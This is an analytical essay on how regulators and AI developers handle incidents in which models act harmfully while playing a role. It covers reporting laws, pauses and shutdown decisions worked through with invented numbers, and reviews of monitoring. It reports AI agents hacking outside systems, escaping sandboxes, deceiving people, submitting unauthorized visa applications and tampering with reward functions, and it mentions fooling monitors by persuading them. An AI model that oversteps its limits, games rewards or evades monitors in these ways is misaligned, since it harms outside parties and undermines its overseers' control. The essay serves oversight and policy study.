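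A California Assembly analysis lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Three require actual harm, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This deception counts only if it occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", as quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

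The exception is reasonable because researchers stage deception on purpose, and if a developer had to report every success, the reports would mostly describe experiments working as planned. It is also narrower than it may look. It applies to tests designed to elicit deception of a developer, and AISI designed its exercise to elicit hacking, so the fake contributors would be hard to fit under it. The clause wouldn't have covered them in any case, because the agent deceived strangers on GitHub, not Anthropic.

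The clause does not excuse deception by a character. A customer's prompt might lead a model to play a rebel who disables the developer's monitoring, and the developer would have to report this if the conduct demonstrated enough added risk. The label could affect that judgment, since a model that deceives its developer only as one unusual character may be less dangerous than one that does so under any prompt. But the developer would need to test this within 15 days of discovering the incident, or within 24 hours if someone's life were in immediate danger.

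California's office of emergency services receives reports under SB 53, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. A report therefore can't replace a quick response by the company itself. New York's amended act mostly follows the Californian model but sets a much shorter reporting deadline.

The White House's requirement is the broadest. On October 8, 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, 19 of them in August. The department had processed none of them. The next day, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full statement in *Anthropic breaches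 spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it didn't make clear what the penalties would be.

The statement does not define an incident, set a minimum level of harm or exempt tests. The task force called the use of government systems "fraudulent", a word that normally implies an intention to deceive. Nobody had shown what the model intended, but the duty to disclose would be the same if the model had thought the visa form was an exercise.

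### Whether a test is exempt

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order corrections and fine them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into the hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. Both companies had already volunteered documents. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

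Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the two companies' replies. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The companies may have a good legal defense. According to the passage that Apollo Research quotes, the AI Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the hacks because they happened during tests. Like the role-play argument, this one treats the conduct as part of an artificial setting, but the organizations that the agents broke into had never agreed to be part of that setting.

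One possible answer is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that this term means temporary tests outside the laboratory with human participants and official approval. A test that reaches the internet by mistake doesn't fit that description well. Another is that the exemption ends when a model goes on the market, but this would help the Commission only with models already on the market when the tests took place.

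Some of a developer's duties must begin before release. Lexis+ notes that the Commission's own guidance treats documenting tests and mitigating systemic risks as partly development-stage duties. A duty to assess a model's risks before selling it would achieve little if it began on the day of sale. Bloomberg's sources likewise suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then investigate how the companies prepared and supervised their tests without deciding what the models believed.

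The exemption makes sense because researchers can't learn how a model misbehaves if provoking it breaks the law. But it only determines whether a regulator can act under the AI Act. It gives a laboratory no reason to leave an agent connected while it attacks someone else's server.

### What false alarms cost

People who want a calmer response raise a serious concern that if every incident gets the same alarm, officials and the public may stop distinguishing between them. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American of the summer's incidents: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions that made the incidents possible. Martin is wary of new laws after every incident, and objects that people have lumped quite different failures together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment,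 while AISI had opened the connection on purpose.

Research on tornado warnings supports the worry. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes in areas with different rates of false alarms. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. The obvious explanation is that people ignored the warnings, though the study doesn't directly show this.

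Fictional villains could produce a great many false alarms. Suppose that the course company runs 10,000 practice sessions a day, and that in 10 of them the agent contacts a real person. A monitor that looks for threatening language catches 9 of those 10, but also flags 5% of the harmless sessions, because the characters are supposed to be threatening. The share of alarms that are real is

real alarms / all alarms = 9 / (9 + 500) ≈ 2%

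A reviewer who checks 509 alarms a day to find nine real ones will soon start closing them unread. Telling reviewers to take role-play less seriously would make this worse, because the nine real cases involve the same characters as the 500 false alarms.

A better monitor would ignore tone and look for messages to addresses outside the company. If it still caught nine of the real cases but flagged only 0.1% of the harmless sessions, there would be about 10 false alarms a day, and nearly half of all alarms would be real. In this example, the way to reduce false alarms is to watch for effects on real people, which the victims would also want.

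Pausing an agent also differs from sounding a tornado siren because software can do it without demanding anyone's attention. New Zealand's government security manual, published by the country's signals intelligence agency (GCSB, 2025), advises staff to contain every incident quickly but not to investigate every event in detail. Its example of an event that doesn't deserve a detailed investigation is a single failed login.

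The White House's requirement lacks any such distinction. Anthropic's October report included cases of models using link-shortening services to get around a limit on their web tool. If companies must immediately disclose every such workaround, officials could miss a report of a real break-in among the notices. Defining "incident" to require a minimum level of harm, or a serious risk of it, would protect officials' attention better than an exception for role-play.

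The people who first decide whether an incident was role-play often work for the company that would pay for a larger response. If the label alone can close a case, they will be tempted to use it whenever a prompt gives the model a name or a story. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI systems, told Scientific American that similar conduct in models from several developers suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. Such a pattern would be hard to see if each case were closed as a separate piece of fiction.

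The course company could let Hale's threats to imaginary suppliers pass without an alarm and review a sample of them each week. If he tries to write to an address outside the company, software should immediately block the message and pause the agent, and a staff member should review the incident within minutes.

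## How the label changes the case for shutdown

Pausing Victor Hale for a few minutes is a very small shutdown. If he has already threatened real suppliers, the course company has to decide how much more to switch off. Its options range from one session to every model that might have the same fault:

| How wide the stop is | What it switches off in Hale's case | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| End the session | The conversation that produced the threat | Nothing from it carries over to the next session |
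| Remove the character or prompt | Hale, in every session | The agent behaves well in its other roles |
| Suspend one kind of use | Every agent that can send email | The harm depends on that tool |
| Withdraw the model | Every product that runs on it | Other models don't have the fault |
| Stop related models | All models with similar training | The fault comes from that training |

A stop can apply to every model but only to some of their activities. For example, the company could bar every model from sending email but let them all keep writing practice dialogues.

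The role-play label matters more here than it did for urgency, because choosing a narrow stop means assuming what caused the threats. If they come from the Hale persona's instructions, removing the persona protects suppliers almost as well as withdrawing the model would, with far less disruption. But if they come from the model, a courteous executive persona that replaces Hale may threaten people too.

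### What would justify a narrow stop

A company that wants to remove only the character should be able to show that it has identified the frame, that the harm does not occur without it, and that it can keep the frame out.

Reading the prompt is not always enough to identify the frame. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a problem the company noticed in February while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Some of its training tasks did include one, and the model had carried the idea over to the others, whose prompts contained nothing to delete. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the tasks.

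Frame-dependence concerns whether the harm disappears without the frame, but the tolerable remaining rate depends on how many agents the company leaves running. At one threat per 1,000 emails, the expected number of threats is 0.4 for an agent that emails 400 suppliers once each, and 20 for 50 such agents.

Whether a company can keep the frame out depends mostly on who writes the prompts. The course company wrote Hale's instructions and can prevent anyone from loading them again. The developer of the underlying model has much less control, because any customer can invent another ruthless executive. Customers will keep recreating the frame, so for the developer it is a normal condition of use.

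The July break-ins involved this kind of frame, since the model was falsely told that it had no internet access. Anthropic has since asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection open. Testers should also confirm that an exercise has a solution, since agents given an impossible task often look for another way to finish it. Both changes should help, but Anthropic sensibly also asks for sealed environments and live monitoring.

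If the company can't find the frame, it should suspend the kind of use in which the harm occurred, because it can't remove anything narrower. If the harm continues without the frame, the company should keep the model away from similar work in any role. If the frame is known but will keep coming back, the company has to judge the model by how it behaves with the frame in place.

The case for stopping related models depends on shared training. Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own training environments with flaws that let a model earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organizations' systems and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did nothing as severe in the cybersecurity simulations. A developer that traces an incident to flawed training tasks should therefore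 check every model trained on them, whatever character the model in the incident was playing.

### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose that a model has done serious harm in character, and its developer has removed the frame and is deciding whether to withdraw the model for a week. All the figures in this example are invented. A severe repeat would cause $2 billion of damage, and a week's pause costs $10 million. If the frame explains the behavior, the chance of a repeat that week is 0.2%, since somebody might recreate the frame. If it doesn't, the chance is 5%. The expected loss from leaving the model on is

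(c × 0.2% + (1 − c) × 5%) × $2 billion

where *c* is the developer's confidence in the label. At 80% confidence, the overall chance of a repeat is 1.16% and the expected loss is $23.2 million, so the developer should pause the model. It should do so even though it considers role-play four times as likely as the alternative, because $20 million of the expected loss comes from the possibility that the label is wrong.

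The developer should pause the model unless the developer is more than about 94% confident that the frame explains the action. If the frame is common, a pause may be justified even at full confidence. For example, if the chance of a repeat is 0.6% even when the frame explains everything, the expected loss is $12 million, and the developer should still pause the model.

The choice is rarely between withdrawing a model and leaving it alone. Say the developer could suspend only the kind of use that led to the harm, at a cost of $1 million a week. If the frame explains the behavior, this prevents 90% of the remaining risk. If it doesn't, the model may cause harm in other uses, and the measure prevents only 30%. The total expected cost for the week, including the cost of the measure itself, is then:

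| Measure | At 80% confidence | At 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model on | $23.2 million | $8.8 million |
| Suspend one kind of use | $15.3 million | $4.9 million |
| Withdraw the model | $10 million | $10 million |

With these figures, withdrawing the model is the best choice up to about 88% confidence in the label, and the narrower stop is best above that. Leaving the model fully available is never the best choice, so greater confidence in the label justifies a narrower stop but doesn't remove the need for one.

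A pause is also more useful if the developer spends the week testing the label, because otherwise it will face the same decision when the week ends. If the tests raise the developer's confidence in the label to 99%, the expected weekly loss falls to about $5 million, and the developer can bring the model back, perhaps with one use still suspended. If the tests lower that confidence to 10%, the expected loss rises to about $90 million a week, and the model should stay off.

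#### What the example leaves out

The result depends heavily on the 5% chance of a repeat without the label, and nobody has good data for such a figure. If the chance were 1%, the expected loss at 80% confidence would be only $7.2 million, and the developer should leave the model on. Two people could therefore agree completely about the role-play evidence and still disagree about the pause.

The example also counts everyone's losses, but a company is likely to consider mainly its own. The developer and its customers bear the cost of a pause, while much of the damage from a repeat would fall on strangers. A developer that expected to pay for a quarter of the damage would count a loss of $5.8 million and keep the model running.

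Some harms from a pause are hard to quantify. Customers may depend on the model for urgent work, or switch to a less safe one. Withdrawal also doesn't affect copies that other people already have, so it is a weak measure for models that anyone can download. But averaging the possible losses gives a small chance of an enormous loss the same weight as a certain smaller one. People may reasonably want more caution than that when the loss would include deaths or couldn't be reversed.

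### What companies stopped in 2026

The narrowest stop is now automatic. After the July incidents, Anthropic introduced a classifier, a program that monitors for attempts by models to probe or escape their test environments. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic's larger pauses covered many models but only a few uses. The company halted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23. It kept the external ones paused for unreleased models while it worked on better containment, and it briefly paused the internal ones too. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier environments in its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. By August 31, it had resumed both kinds of evaluation and most of the training, but some high-risk environments remained off until staff could review them or update the classifier.

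OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its agents hacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it had paused training environments to gain time for real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes. Basing a pause's length on such safeguards is a good approach, because the company can check whether the monitoring works while people are still arguing about what the models believed. Anthropic didn't publish its detailed analysis of the models' reasoning until September 9, after most of the work had restarted.

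Anthropic's list of measures doesn't include withdrawing a released model. In July, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the conduct in the break-ins. That is a better reason for a narrow stop than the role-play label, since a filter that blocks hacking does so regardless of why the model is hacking. But selected partners use Mythos 5 without those cybersecurity safeguards, and at the end of August Anthropic was still developing rules for them. Anthropic considered Mythos 5's session the most worrying.

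The pauses were probably also too narrow. During testing, a Claude model submitted visa applications to the State Department, nearly all of them in August, after Anthropic had tightened its hacking exercises. The company had focused on the kind of test in which it had found the harm, while models in other tests could still reach real websites. If it had asked in July what the models could reach, and not only which exercises had gone wrong, it might have turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations sooner.

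#### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The widest shutdown of the year came before any of these incidents were public. On Friday, June 12, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public that week, while it had tightly limited access to the more advanced Mythos 5. The order arrived in the afternoon, and Anthropic had taken both models offline by that night, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

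AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled the models for all users, although the US order concerned only foreign nationals. Presumably Anthropic had no quick and reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals.

Anthropic said that the order didn't specify the government's national security concerns. It called the matter a misunderstanding and argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts". The restrictions lasted until about July 1, when ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) described them as a weekslong ban tied to cybersecurity. A ban on foreign users suggests that the government was worried about what people might do with the models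 rather than about an agent that had acted on its own, so the case isn't a precedent for how to treat role-play. But it shows that a developer can withdraw a leading model within hours, so a company that keeps one running after an incident can't say that withdrawal is technically impossible.

### Explaining an incident away

Developers may have strong reasons not to use that ability. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* describes a "catch-then-shut-down plan", in which a developer stops using a model after catching it trying to escape. Redwood acknowledges that this might seem to ask absurdly little. But in 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, argued that developers may not do even that, because they may explain the attempt away.

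This could easily happen without anyone lying. The developer finds a log of commands that is compatible with several motives. The staff have worked with the model for months and mostly found it helpful. Withdrawing it would be very expensive and might leave a less careful competitor in the lead. The developer can then attribute the commands to role-play, an explanation with research behind it, since models do learn from stories in which AIs escape.

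Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* recommends planning for cases where developers knowingly, and sometimes without good justification, keep deploying models that scheme against them.

The events of 2026 partly support Shlegeris. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who scrutinizes AI companies. One concerns a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the break-ins were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later walked this back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the letter better. Although Anthropic blamed a configuration error and not a persona, its explanation placed the cause outside the model before anyone had finished examining the model, as a role-play label can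 also do.

The same events also count against Shlegeris's prediction. Anthropic stopped the evaluations on the day it found suspicious transcripts, looked for incidents that none of the victims it reached had noticed, and published evidence that undermined its own first explanation. A company determined to explain everything away would have done none of this. But stopping the evaluations was a much smaller sacrifice than withdrawing a leading product, which is the case Shlegeris was worried about. None of the four incidents was an escape attempt either, so his prediction remains mostly untested.

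Defenders of the developers can also reply that the innocent explanation may be true. Models do misread staged exercises, and a rule that ignored explanations would force a company to withdraw a model because of a badly written test. This is a good objection to automatic withdrawal but a weaker one to a pause, because the company can use the pause to check whether the explanation holds.

Explanations are more dangerous when a company accepts them one at a time. Suppose that five incidents each have an innocent explanation that is 80% likely to be correct. If the explanations are independent, the chance that all five are correct is

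0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Someone who reviews each incident separately will close all five cases, even though there is a two-in-three chance that at least one of them deserved a wider stop. Reviewers should therefore count incidents across characters and settings, and re-examine the earlier explanations whenever a new one is offered.

#### Deciding in advance, and letting others judge

A developer could reduce the temptation by deciding before an incident which findings will trigger which kind of stop. Anthropic has moved away from firm promises of this kind. Calvin says the latest version of its safety policy abandons the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when the next incident may look nothing like the last one, but it means people will make the decision when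 they are under the most pressure.

Outside reviewers could relieve some of that pressure. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR employees roughly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). METR can publish its analysis of incidents without the company's approval. Anthropic can still require it to remove certain kinds of confidential information, and makes the final decision about what falls into those categories. METR may state publicly what access it actually had. A team like this could check a claim of role-play against the full records, but it cannot order a shutdown, so its influence depends on whether publication would embarrass the company into acting.

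### Whether the label will carry less weight as models improve

In its risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" as of July 15, up from "very low" in its previous report, as the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. In METR's October 2026 review of the report, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the new rating, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and they weren't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

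Their criticism applies directly to role-play. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes *pervasive* misalignment, which affects a model's conduct generally, from *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears only in some situations. Conduct that depends on a character or a story is context-dependent almost by definition. Anthropic had argued that severe and still unknown forms of context-dependent misalignment were unlikely. Jurkovic and colleagues replied that later incidents included such forms, which casts doubt on the whole argument that they are rare. So if a developer shows that a harm occurs only within a certain character or story, the harm belongs to a category that people are still bad at predicting.

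The reviewers also found that Anthropic's benchmark for covert abilities was a poor substitute for testing whether a model could get past the company's internal monitoring. It left out some methods that models have since used in real incidents, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. After reading examples in the unpublished version of the report, they judged the monitoring weaker than public evidence suggested. They recommended attacking the whole monitoring system in tests to find its gaps. If monitoring is weak, a developer can't easily confirm that it has kept a frame out, so a narrow stop is harder to justify.

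This review was fairly light. Anthropic could veto its publication but required no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR has relied on limited ability before. In a May 2026 review of a different risk, that AI could automate research and development, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence didn't support a rating of "very low". It accepted the rating anyway because other evidence had since shown that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do such work in key fields. Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still considered the catastrophic risk low, but found it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Limited ability is a good reason for reassurance, but in this field it may not last long.

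The invented example makes it possible to see what greater ability does to the label. The confidence that a developer needs before leaving the model on is

c = (5% − cost of the pause ÷ damage from a repeat) ÷ (5% − 0.2%)

If a pause costs $10 million and a repeat would cause $2 billion of damage, the developer must be about 94% sure that the model does harm only in character to justify skipping the pause, as calculated earlier. If a more capable model could cause $4 billion of damage, the developer would need to be about 99% sure. Above $5 billion, even certainty wouldn't justify skipping the pause, because a model that does harm only in character still has a 0.2% chance of doing it again that week, and the expected damage would exceed the cost of the pause.

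The cost of a pause will probably grow too, as more people depend on the models. If the damage rose to $5 billion and the cost of the pause to $25 million, the required confidence would return to 94%. The label matters less only where the possible damage grows faster than the models' usefulness. This seems likely for agents that can break into other people's systems, since one agent's mistake can affect thousands of organizations that never chose to use it. It seems much less likely for a chatbot that plays negotiators in a training course.

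More capable models could also become better at telling real systems from staged ones, which would lower the chance of a repeat. The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's sandbox tests is some evidence for this. But how confident a developer needs to be depends on the stakes as well as the chance of a repeat, and that confidence is harder to reach when models often suspect they are in a test. A developer may then no longer be able to gather enough evidence for the label within a week, and may find it easier to limit what the model can reach before any incident happens.
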